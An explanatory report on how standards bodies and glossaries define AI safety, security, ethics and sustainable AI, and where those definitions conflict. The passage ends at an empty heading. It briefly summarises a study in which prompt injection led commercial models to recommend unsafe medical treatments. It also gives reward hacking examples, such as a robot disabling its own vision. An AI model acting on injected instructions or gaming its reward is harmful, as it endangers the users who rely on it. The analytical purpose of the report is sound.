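# AI safety, AI ethics, AI security and sustainable AI: how standards and glossaries define them and where the definitions conflict

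## What do the four terms refer to, and why do they overlap?

AI safety, AI security, AI ethics and sustainable AI all refer to work on the harms that artificial intelligence can do and the values it ought to respect. AI ethics is the study and practice of judging AI by moral values such as fairness, accountability and respect for rights. AI security usually means protecting AI systems, their data and their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from attack. Sustainable AI deals with the environmental, and sometimes social, harm from building and running AI, and also with using AI for sustainability. AI safety is the hardest of the four to define, because its meaning ranges from preventing accidental harm from AI systems to preventing any harm from AI. Standards bodies, governments and companies use all four terms but disagree about which ones include the others.

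A medical case illustrates the difficulty. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors traced his paranoia and hallucinations to sodium bromide, which he had bought online and used in place of table salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered. The doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so they could not confirm what it told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning.

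BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) treats the case as a safety failure because companies released chatbots without mandatory safety trials or agreed benchmarks for preventing harm. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson for OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, also used the word "safety", saying that the company's safety teams work to reduce such risks. The spokesperson pointed to terms of service that rule out use for diagnosis or treatment.

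An ethicist could also take up the case and ask who is responsible for medical advice that no doctor gave. A later lawsuit raises that question as well as the question of safety. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that the plaintiff accuses OpenAI of putting profit ahead of public safety and of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replies that it does not intend the chatbot to replace medical professionals.

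The bromide case is less clearly a security matter, because there is no sign of an attacker in it. But an attacker can produce the same kind of advice. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) used prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a model reads, to get three commercial models to recommend unsafe treatments in 102 of 108 simulated consultations. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* treats such harmful output as a cybersecurity threat. A patient reading the advice could not tell whether it came from an attack or a mistake. Sustainable AI is the only one of the four terms with little bearing on the case, since good and bad advice take about the same electricity to produce.

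The terms overlap because they are based on different criteria. Security concerns a cause (an attack), safety an outcome (harm to someone), and ethics a standard of judgement. A single event can fall under all three if an attack harms someone and raises a moral problem.

### Safety and security before AI

The distinction between safety and security is much older than AI. Engineers generally use "safety" for harm that a system does, typically by accident, and "security" for harm that attackers do to a system. *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020) identifies two separate criteria in the academic definitions. The first is intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering malicious acts. The second is direction, with safety protecting the surroundings from the system and security protecting the system from its surroundings.

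The two criteria usually give the same answer, but not always. A flood that wrecks a power station is a safety matter by intent, because nobody meant it to happen, but a security matter by direction, because the surroundings harm the system. Deliberately using a working machine to hurt people is the reverse, a security matter by intent and a safety matter by direction. How to classify this kind of misuse has become a persistent dispute in AI.

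Language adds to the confusion between safety and security. Spiekermann points out that German has one word for both, *Sicherheit*, as Spanish does with *seguridad*. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the two terms are used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps even among engineers.

Safety and security also developed as separate professions. Safety specialists learned from accidents in hazardous industries. Security mostly meant the defence of the state until the end of the Cold War, and many civilian industries gave it serious attention only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bieder and Pettersen Gould note that security screeners and safety staff at airports still have different training and use different technology. Safety researchers want results made public, while security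 researchers may have to keep theirs confidential.

International nuclear law separates safety from security. The Convention on Nuclear Safety and a joint convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste cover safety, while the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and a convention against nuclear terrorism cover security. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, takes advice from one expert group on safety and another on security.

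The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It assigns earthquakes, burst pipes and operators' mistakes to safety, and theft and sabotage to security. Both are meant to protect people, society and the environment, and they often use the same equipment. A containment building, for example, holds radioactive material in after an accident and also protects the reactor from an assault. But a measure that helps one can hurt the other. Barriers that slow intruders also slow emergency crews, and guards may have to take up firing positions with safety equipment in their line of fire.

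Twelve years later, the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) still defined security as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts". But a note adds that there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security, and describes safety as the broader issue of harm from radiation, "whatever the cause". Under that description, sabotage that releases radiation would be a safety matter as well as a security one.

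This looseness causes practical problems. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), by two IAEA advisory groups, states that different meanings of the same terms can hamper cooperation, and recommends one common glossary. The agency had combined its safety and security vocabularies in a single volume a few months earlier, but acknowledged in the foreword that several entries, especially on security, still needed reconciling.

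Computer security aims to protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read it, integrity means that nobody can alter it without permission, and availability means that people with permission can get it when they need it. For an AI company, the theft of model weights breaches confidentiality, tampering with training data breaches integrity, and a flood of requests that knocks a chatbot offline breaches availability. As far as anyone knows, all three properties held in the bromide case, since the service was working and nobody had interfered with it, so a secure chatbot can still be unsafe. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, integrity failed first and the dangerous advice followed, which shows that an attacker can make an insecure chatbot unsafe.

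### Where the AI terms came from

People worried about machines harming humans before the term "AI safety" was common. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) mentions a proposal, made more than twenty years earlier, to formalise Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans. It also mentions a body of work on superintelligent AI, most of it rather philosophical. The paper focuses instead on accidents in machine learning, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". It notes that reducing the risk of such accidents was often called "AI safety" in public discussion.

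"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate how an AI system can fail without anyone intending harm. The robot might knock over a vase while taking a quicker route, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. It might throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or use methods it learned in the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

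The best-known research agenda with "AI safety" in its title, published by Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is mainly about accidents. It treats privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as separate topics that are "closely related to or overlap with" accidents, so deliberate misuse falls outside its main subject. A footnote also distinguishes security problems, in which someone attacks a legitimate AI system, such as a criminal fooling face recognition, from abuse, in which someone uses AI to attack others, such as a criminal training a system to break into websites.

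Later writers extended the term "AI safety" in different ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 definitions with real cases to find aspects that existing frameworks handle badly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues added the monitoring of AI systems and "systemic safety", which includes cyberattacks that AI makes worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats accidents as one category of risk alongside misuse and misalignment. *Definitions*, from the textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives one of the broadest versions, under which AI systems should not "inadvertently or deliberately cause harm or danger to humans or the environment". Read literally, this includes part of sustainable AI.

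Governments widened the meaning of AI safety further. In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele observe that neither researchers nor regulators define the term consistently, and that policymakers use it for AI's harms in general. Their example is the executive order that US President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, which covered harms ranging from intellectual property violations to chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

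AI security grew out of computer security and deals with what an adversary can do to a machine learning system. AI ethics drew on moral philosophy and on research into discrimination and privacy. Sustainable AI came from concern about the environmental impact of computing.

Writers still disagree about how AI ethics and AI safety fit together, and sometimes the disagreement shows only in how they organize a book. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a work of ethics with a section on safety, while CeSIA defines AI ethics in a chapter on safety and then mostly leaves it aside. The way a book is organized is weak evidence for a theory of either field, but it can determine which terms students learn to use.

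### Three things that one name can mean

Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same term for different kinds of things. "AI safety" can mean a property of a system, as when an engineer asks whether a chatbot is safe enough for patients. It can also mean a field of research, or the set of problems that a safety institute or a company's safety team is responsible for. "AI ethics", "AI security" and "sustainable AI" can also be used in these three ways.

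A claim can be true for one of these meanings and false for another. At a nuclear plant, safety as a property depends partly on security, because a saboteur who reaches the cooling pumps can cause a release of radiation. That does not make security a branch of safety research, or mean that the guards should report to the head of safety. Similarly, a company may be right that its model cannot be safe unless it is secure, and still have good reasons to keep separate safety and security teams. A team's name is also an unreliable guide to its work. A "safety team" may work mostly on fraud or attacks because the organisation needed somebody to handle them.

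### Four ways to relate two terms

When a document defines two of these terms, the relation between them takes one of four forms.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | No problem belongs to both terms. | In its 2010 report for the IAEA, the safety group assigns unintended events to safety and malicious acts to security. |
| Overlapping | Some problems belong to both, and each term also covers problems of its own. | Amodei and colleagues describe work on fairness, privacy and security as closely related to, or overlapping with, work on accidents. |
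| One inside the other (nesting) | Every problem under the smaller term also falls under the larger one. | CeSIA treats alignment, making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value, as narrower than AI safety. |
| Both under an umbrella | A third term covers them both. | Many standards list safety and security among the qualities of "trustworthy AI". |

Grouping two terms under an umbrella term leaves open whether they are separate, overlapping or nested. Two fields can share a heading in a policy document for years without anyone deciding which one covers jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent).

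Overlap can also be mistaken for nesting, where one term falls entirely inside another. Strictly read, safety and security overlap in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, although it calls safety the "broader" issue, which suggests that security falls inside it. The glossary limits safety to harm from exposure to radiation, while security also covers threats to property and society. If thieves take nuclear material and the police recover it before anyone is exposed, there has been a security event but, on this wording, no harm of the kind that safety covers.

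### What force a definition has

A definition's authority depends on the document that contains it. A law binds the people and organisations within its scope, and its definitions help to determine who has to comply. A standard is a document agreed by a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its normative parts set requirements, while its informative parts only explain. Companies generally follow standards by choice, unless a law, a regulator or a contract obliges them to. Coleman and colleagues point to aviation, which has both technical standards and mandatory regulations on airworthiness, crew competence and flight.

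A glossary records or recommends how a term is used. In the words of the IAEA, it is "not the place to specify requirements or guidance". For example, the agency's definition of "regulatory body" requires an organisation to have legal authority from its government to conduct the regulatory process. Only the agency's safety standards require it to be independent of the industry it regulates, so a regulator without that independence would meet the definition but break the standards. Similarly, meeting a definition of "AI system" or "safety team" does not show that the system or team is any good.

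Legal definitions are also limited, because lawmakers write them for one text. The IAEA glossary lists four meanings of "nuclear facility". Three come from treaties, and the agency advises against using those anywhere else. Under the convention on nuclear terrorism, the term covers even a reactor on a spacecraft, whereas the convention on spent fuel and waste limits it to civilian facilities and their land, buildings and equipment. The agency therefore warns drafters of national laws that binding treaties may use words differently from its glossary. A glossary entry becomes binding only when a law, regulation or contract adopts it.

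## How do ISO and IEC standards divide safety, security and ethics?

ISO and IEC cover functional safety, attacks on AI systems, and ethics in separate documents, and no single document sets the boundaries between AI safety, AI security and AI ethics. Their basic AI vocabulary groups safety and security under trustworthiness but defines neither. SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is responsible for most of these documents. The newest one on attacks comes from SC 27, a committee on information security.

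ISO and IEC technical reports, marked TR in the document number, only provide information. Technical specifications, marked TS, and full International Standards, which have neither mark, can also set requirements.

### Trustworthiness as an umbrella

SC 42's vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working table for comparing the committee's documents, reproduces its main definitions. The standard defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". A note gives safety, security, privacy, reliability, resilience, availability, integrity, authenticity, accountability, transparency, quality and usability as examples of qualities it includes.

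Safety and security are therefore two examples of qualities that can make a system trustworthy, and NIST, the US standards agency, also treats them this way. The note does not treat either as part of the other. The list is also incomplete, since it begins with "for instance", and another note states that the relevant qualities vary with the sector, product and technology.

The definition leaves open whose expectations count. It comes from an earlier technical report, TR 24028, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. This would include a thief who plans to steal a model's weights. Nobody intends to meet the thief's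 expectations, so users of the definition have to make their own ethical decision about which expectations are legitimate.

An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee for information technology, proposed the wording as a common definition for all the subcommittees, not just for AI. JTC 1 then published a short general vocabulary, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), which has separate entries for safety and security.

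ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary, does not consistently use trustworthiness as an umbrella term. Its introduction lists "properties like trustworthiness, robustness, resilience, reliability, accuracy, safety, security and privacy", treating trustworthiness as a property alongside safety and security instead of a category that includes them.

### What the table of contents can show

Clause 5.15 of ISO/IEC 22989 discusses trustworthiness. After a general subclause, it has subclauses on robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness. None has safety or security in its title. Societal impact has its own clause, 5.18.

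The note to SC 42's definition of trustworthiness lists safety, security, privacy and accountability, but none of them has its own subclause. Only three of the twelve qualities in the note do (reliability, resilience and transparency). The other five of the eight subclauses cover qualities that the note leaves out, including fairness. Because the two lists don't match, a missing heading is poor evidence that a quality falls outside trustworthiness. The general subclause or another clause may still discuss it.

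In the contents, the committee put fairness, which many people would call an ethical matter, under trustworthiness. It listed the effects of AI on society separately, at the same level as trustworthiness.

The numbering of the definitions is better evidence that the 2022 vocabulary omits "safety" and "security". Its trustworthiness terms run almost alphabetically from 3.5.1 to 3.5.18. SC 42's matrix lists "robustness" as 3.5.12, and another entry refers to "stakeholder" as 3.5.13, which leaves no room for either word between them. The matrix takes its definitions of the two words from TR 24028 and a report on software testing, and marks them as early working definitions that are "now deprecated". The 2022 vocabulary replaced some of TR 24028's definitions, such as those of bias and accountability, but not those of safety or security.

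### Safety as freedom from intolerable risk

The older definition of safety comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write about safety in any standard. TR 24028 quotes the 2014 edition, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

This definition does not mention intent, so a risk of injury counts in the same way whether it comes from a worn cable or a saboteur. Unlike the IAEA, Guide 51 does not separate accidents from malicious acts. The definition covers a limited range of harms. The man in the bromide case suffered harm in this sense, but an AI system that unfairly refuses someone a loan or reveals their address has not, on a plain reading, injured them or damaged their property.

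Safety is also a matter of degree, because some risk is tolerable. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a word-for-word adoption of SC 42's report TR 5469, describes tolerable risk as the amount of risk accepted in a particular setting, given the current state of the art. A factory owner and the people who work beside the machines may well disagree about how much risk to accept, and the definition does not specify whose acceptance counts.

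TR 24028 takes its definition of safety from Guide 51 but its definition of risk from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Combining the two definitions makes safety too broad, because it can then cover a company's risk of missing its sales target.

TR 5469 avoids this by labelling its two definitions of risk separately. Organisational risk has the ISO 31000 meaning. Functional safety risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the rest of the report uses only this meaning. Both reports define safety in the same words, but what the definition covers depends on which meaning of "risk" applies.

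### One hazard, worked through

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. TR 5469 follows IEC 61508, the main family of standards on the subject, which gives three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: designing equipment to be inherently safe, adding guards and protective devices, and giving users information. TR 5469 covers only the use of AI in the second step.

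One of the report's examples is a machine with a human operator nearby. A sensor measures the distance to the operator by timing reflected light, and an AI model uses the measurements to determine how close the operator may safely come. In the report's terms, the machine is the "equipment under control". Its moving parts are the hazard, and the hazardous event is the operator coming within reach of those parts while they are moving. The safety function prevents that event from causing an injury, for instance by stopping the machine in time.

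To see how this can fail, suppose the machine takes half a second to stop and the operator walks at 1.6 metres per second. The operator covers 0.8 metres in that time, so a model that triggers the stop at one metre leaves a margin of 0.2 metres. The factory then speeds the machine up so that stopping takes a full second, but the model still triggers at one metre. The operator can reach the machine in about 0.6 seconds, while it is still moving.

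The sensor measures correctly, the software has no bug, and the model gives the answer it learned in training, but the correct answer has changed. TR 5469 calls this problem concept drift. The higher speed has made an injury more likely and perhaps more severe. If the combined risk is no longer tolerable, the machine is no longer safe, even though no part has failed.

The report suggests ways to detect drift while the system is running and to retrain the model on data that fits the new conditions. Retraining is also risky, because someone must know when an update is safe to install and whether it has failed. The report also recommends a separate supervision function that takes over when it detects a problem. In the example, this could be a simple light barrier that stops the machine whenever anyone crosses a fixed line, regardless of the model's output.

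TR 5469 also treats reward hacking and safe exploration as risk factors. Both problems appear in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. TR 5469's example of reward hacking is a camera system that earns rewards for detecting people. The system learns to follow people it has already found, so it may miss critical events elsewhere. Like the 2016 paper, TR 5469 emphasizes accidents.

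TR 5469 is a technical report, so it cannot require a factory to do any of this. It notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some of them forbid it. SC 42 is therefore preparing TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, the requirements cover three situations. AI may form part of the safety function, as in the example. A safety function without AI may protect people from a system that uses AI, as the light barrier would. Or engineers may use AI to design the safety function. In each case, the new specification is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards.

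The bromide case fits poorly into this scheme. The man came to harm, so the case concerns safety as Guide 51 defines it. But the chatbot was not protecting anyone from a piece of equipment, so functional safety engineers could accept that the chatbot was unsafe and still regard the problem as outside their discipline.

### Attacks and the definition of security

TR 24028 defines security as the degree to which a system protects information and data, so that people and other systems have only the access appropriate to their authorisation. The definition comes from a standard on software quality and, like the definition of safety, does not mention intent. The safety definition covers health, property and the environment, while the security definition covers information and data.

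TR 24028's definition of security is too narrow for the threats the report lists. Under "AI specific security threats", it covers data poisoning (tampering with training data), model stealing, threats to hardware, and adversarial attacks. In an adversarial attack, small changes to an input, often too slight for a human to notice, make a model give a very different answer. TR 5469 describes researchers who did this with stickers on physical objects. Someone who puts a sticker in front of a camera has not gained access to any data, so the attack is not clearly a breach of security as TR 24028 defines it.

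Suppose the machine in the factory uses a camera, and someone puts up a pattern that makes the operator appear further away. The injury is the same as before, and under Guide 51 it is still a failure of safety. TR 5469 accepts this to the extent that it aims to keep the machine safe even during an attack, but it does not address how to control the attack itself. For attacks that break the software, it refers readers to established security standards, but it warns that those standards are not enough for inputs that fool a model while the software runs normally.

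TR 5469 notes that the properties that make a system resilient to attack can also contradict those that ensure functional safety, and leaves the conflict to "higher level" decisions about the whole system. It gives no example at that point, but one could be a machine that stops whenever its input looks suspicious, which protects the operator but gives an attacker an easy way to halt production.

The report adds that protection is sometimes unnecessary if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. This might apply to an operator who tricks the sensor on their own machine. Engineers may find this exception practical, but it assumes that people who defeat a safeguard have freely accepted the consequences, which may not be true of a tired worker under pressure to meet a quota.

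SC 27 has published a standard on attacks against AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). It aims to help organisations understand, detect and mitigate AI-specific threats throughout a system's life. ISO's summary, quoted in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, gives data poisoning and model theft as examples and adds that established cybersecurity practices remain essential.

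27090 covers threats *to* AI systems, which matches the direction criterion that Bieder and Pettersen Gould found in older definitions. Someone who uses a working chatbot to write fraudulent emails threatens other people rather than the chatbot, so this misuse appears to fall outside the standard. It would not clearly be a safety matter under Guide 51 either, because losing money to fraud is not an injury and not obviously damage to property.

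### Where ethics goes

SC 42 has a separate technical report on ethics, TR 24368, *Overview of ethical and societal concerns*. ISO's catalogue also lists two SC 42 technical specifications in preparation. TS 22443, which will give guidance on societal concerns and ethical considerations, had reached the approval stage by June 2026. TS 25571, an example template for documenting the ethical issues of an AI system, was still a committee draft. Safety is a property that a system can have or lack, but the committee, to judge by these titles, treats ethics mainly as a set of concerns for an organisation to consider and record.

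Fairness is an exception, since it appears among the qualities of trustworthy systems. SC 42's definition of bias has also become more neutral. In 2020, TR 24028 defined bias as "favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others". The 2022 definition in SC 42's matrix is a "systematic difference in treatment". Favouritism is normally a criticism, but under the newer wording a system that treats children differently from adults is biased even if the difference is sensible. The newer definition gives no test for judging which differences are unfair.

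Suppose the factory machine's sensor judges distance less accurately when the operator uses a wheelchair. If few operators do, the average risk across the workforce may look tolerable while the risk to those few is not. The definition of functional safety risk includes probability and severity, but not who bears the risk. An engineer could assess each group separately, but the reason for doing so would come from fairness, not from the definition.

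Other moral terms get little attention. TR 24028 defines values as the beliefs an organisation adheres to and the standards it seeks to observe, so these values may differ from those of the people its system affects. The row for human dignity in SC 42's matrix is empty because no document in the comparison defined or discussed the term.

It is also unclear whether ethics belongs under trustworthiness. The matrix, which compares documents for qualities of trustworthiness, includes the ethics report. TR 24028 covers bias in the same clause as security threats, but confines other work on societal issues to a one-page annex. A compendium from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) lists "Trustworthiness of AI Systems including Governance" and "Societal Concerns and Ethics" as separate topics. These groupings organize documents without offering a theory of how the fields relate.

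### Which committee writes which document

| Document | Subject | Committee | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI vocabulary | SC 42 | Published July 2022; under review |
| 22989, Amendment 1 | Terms for generative AI | SC 42 | Draft; voting closed November 2025 |
| 22989, Amendment 2 | Not given in the title | SC 42 | Project registered October 2025 |
| TR 24028 | Trustworthiness | SC 42 | Published 2020 |
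| TR 24368 | Ethical and societal concerns | SC 42 | Published |
| TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI | SC 42 | Published 2024 |
| TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Functional safety and AI | SC 42 | Committee drafts, past the comment stage, in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Security threats to AI systems | SC 27 | Published 14 October 2026 |

The vocabulary may therefore change, but probably not soon. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) describes Amendment 1 only as adding terms for generative AI, so there is no sign that it will define safety or security. The European version, listed as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is planned for publication in March 2027. Europe adopted the existing 2022 text unchanged, as BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) records, and the rules of the European standards bodies require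 their members in 34 countries to make it a national standard.

The committee structure only partly matches the split between safety and security. The match is clearest for security, since SC 27 wrote 27090. But SC 42's reports on trustworthiness and functional safety also discuss poisoned data and adversarial attacks, and ISO's catalogue lists a new SC 42 project on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

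Safety is divided differently. The IEC subcommittee SC 65A is responsible for IEC 61508, while SC 42 is responsible for the documents that apply functional safety to AI. Much of the language still comes from functional safety, and 12 of the 17 definitions in TR 5469 are from IEC 61508. This explains why two SC 42 reports can use different meanings of "risk". The meaning depends more on the profession a definition came from than on the committee that published it.

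Ethics has no comparable committee. ISO's page on SC 42 lists dozens of committees that exchange documents with it, including SC 27, SC 65A and a committee on the safety of machinery, but none has "ethics" in its title. Outside organisations such as UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation also have links with SC 42 and may bring ethical concerns to it. But ISO and IEC had no established set of definitions that standards on AI ethics could draw on, as they had for functional safety.

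National bodies also divide the work differently. In Germany, DIN assigns the first part of TS 22440 to a committee on functional safety. In Britain, the proposal for the second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, went out for comment under the national committee on AI. So specialists in different fields may review parts of the same specification, depending on the country.

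## How do NIST and the EU–US glossary define the terms?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists safety and security as separate qualities of trustworthy AI, as ISO and IEC do, but it also defines both. In 2023 a group of EU and US experts adopted nearly the same definitions. Neither list has an entry for AI ethics or sustainable AI. The US documents differ most over misuse. Some wordings treat any misuse as a security problem, while others include only misuse that requires tricking the model.

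### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: safety; security and resilience; validity and reliability; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

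NIST defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". It took this wording from *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary*, which ISO and IEC's joint committee published in 2022. Like the Guide 51 definition, this one does not mention intent. But Guide 51 allows tolerable risks, whereas this definition requires safety only under certain conditions and does not specify who defines them.

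That gap matters in the bromide case. OpenAI's terms rule out using ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, so the company could argue that the man used it outside the defined conditions. NIST's guidance could support either side. It says that responsible decisions by end users help make a system safer, along with responsible design and clear information. But it also says that systems should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings, a requirement it puts under "valid and reliable" instead of "safe".

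NIST defines a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that "prevent unauthorized access and use". A resilient system can withstand unexpected events, or unexpected changes in its environment or use. NIST calls security and resilience distinct but adds that security includes resilience. Taken literally, this makes surviving a flood part of security, although a flood is not an attack. NIST also extends resilience to "abuse or misuse" of a model or its data, so using a working chatbot to commit fraud becomes a security problem too. Its list of common security concerns is narrower: adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the theft of models, training data or other intellectual property.

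Fairness is the item on NIST's list closest to ethics, which the list does not include. NIST describes fairness as concern for equality and equity, and warns that standards of fairness differ between cultures. Bias can arise from institutions, unrepresentative data or human thinking, even when no one intends to discriminate. Removing harmful bias does not guarantee fairness, because a system may make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unusable for people with disabilities.

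NIST treats trustworthiness as an umbrella term that covers safety, security and fairness, but it leaves the boundaries between them open and does not explain how safety and security relate to each other. Its diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, and "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box because it relates to all of them. Safety, security and fairness have no special position. The text warns that characteristics can conflict, and that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable.

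An earlier NIST draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), ranked the terms on three levels. Security was a technical attribute, which engineers could in principle measure automatically. Safety was a "socio-technical" attribute, which needs human judgement, as when experts decide whether a drug is safe enough to approve. Fairness was a guiding principle, which depends on a society's values. The draft weakened the distinction between security and safety by adding that people judge security, as a value, in much the same way as safety. The 2023 framework dropped the three levels and called all the characteristics socio-technical.

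The draft also compared its categories with an EU list that includes "environmental and societal well-being". NIST's categories had no equivalent, and its seven characteristics of 2023 have none either. They mention the environment only in the definition of safety, so they would cover a model's electricity use only if it endangered the environment.

These definitions may change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page states that the agency is revising the 2023 text but gives no date for the new version. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure.

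### A glossary with room for rival definitions

NIST's glossary has a different purpose from its framework. It is meant to make readers aware of a term's several meanings, "not to declare one specific meaning" (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023, *The Language of Trustworthy AI*). The team began with a database in early 2022, had defined about 150 terms by May and had a list of about 500 by the autumn. Each term can have up to five definitions, and further columns hold legal definitions, synonyms, related terms and notes.

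The compilers looked first to existing glossaries, such as those in ISO standards and government reports, and then to scholarly papers, textbooks and software documentation. They also used journalism, dictionaries and ordinary websites. If they found no written definition of a term, they sometimes used one for a similar term. The glossary covered 511 terms, of which 218 had at least two definitions and 293 had only one.

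NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, describes NIST's entry for accountability, an ethics-related term, as substantially similar to the one in the EU–US list. There, accountability can mean an assigned responsibility, the ability to trace an action to whoever performed it, or an organisation's duty to answer for what it does. A company that keeps good logs could meet the second definition without meeting the third.

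NIST's *Glossary* page still offered its collection of definitions as a beta spreadsheet in July 2026, more than three years after its release. NIST says this is because it is still working on ways to visualise the relationships between terms, and that a final release will follow "at a later date". The visualisation chapter in the 2023 document contains only the word "Forthcoming". NIST has therefore not yet published a map of which terms overlap or contain others.

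The glossary collects other people's definitions, so quoting it does not show what NIST itself means by a term. The framework is better evidence of that.

### What the EU and the United States agreed on

The EU–US glossary was meant to give each term a single definition. In December 2022 the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council (2022), a forum for officials from both sides, announced plans for a shared understanding of basic AI terms. The first edition of its *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* followed on 31 May 2023, with 65 terms. For each term it prints the EU definition, the US definition and the final wording, so readers can see which side's text the final wording uses.

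For "safety", the EU column used the accident definition from the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and the US column used the same wording as NIST's framework. The final text uses the US wording. It is broader than the EU column's definition because it doesn't depend on intent, so deliberate harm counts. It is also narrower, because the harm has to threaten life, health, property or the environment. A hiring tool that accidentally rejects qualified women fits the EU column's definition of an accident but probably falls outside the final definition of safety.

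The idea of accidental harm moved to the list's final definitions of "robustness" and "trustworthy AI", which both include a warning about unintentional harm despite good intentions.

The EU–US glossary's EU column has no entry for "security". The final definition comes from NIST's framework and covers an AI system's protection mechanisms, design and maintenance, which are meant to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. The glossary omits NIST's phrase about preventing unauthorised access and use. It also defines resilience to attacks, accidents and natural threats in a separate entry, not as part of security. Both choices narrow the term, because NIST links misuse to security in those passages.

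The EU–US glossary defines two of the four field names, safety and security, as qualities of AI systems. It has no entry for AI ethics, but it defines related terms such as discrimination, human values, and value sensitive design, which it also calls "ethics-by-design". Its definition of trustworthy AI combines the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) with NIST's seven characteristics without matching characteristics to components, though fairness may belong to the ethical component and safety to the robust one. The glossary has no entry for sustainable AI either. The closest entry is "human-centric AI", which mentions environmental well-being and sustainable development.

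The experts agreed on a definition of "safety" but set aside 41 terms that legislators or other institutions were still working on, including "harm", "misuse" and "risk".

According to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024), the second edition of the glossary appeared in April 2024, after a meeting in Leuven, Belgium. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council had received 34 responses to a call for comments, and its experts added 13 terms and amended 24, but neither safety nor security was among these. The experts defined a few terms they had earlier set aside, including deepfakes and training data, but not harm, misuse or risk.

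The experts took the lack of comments on 24 of the original 65 terms as evidence of an emerging consensus. That is weak evidence, since people may stay silent about a definition because they don't use it. The list also has limited force because it does not aim to harmonise the two legal systems completely.

### When misuse counts as an attack

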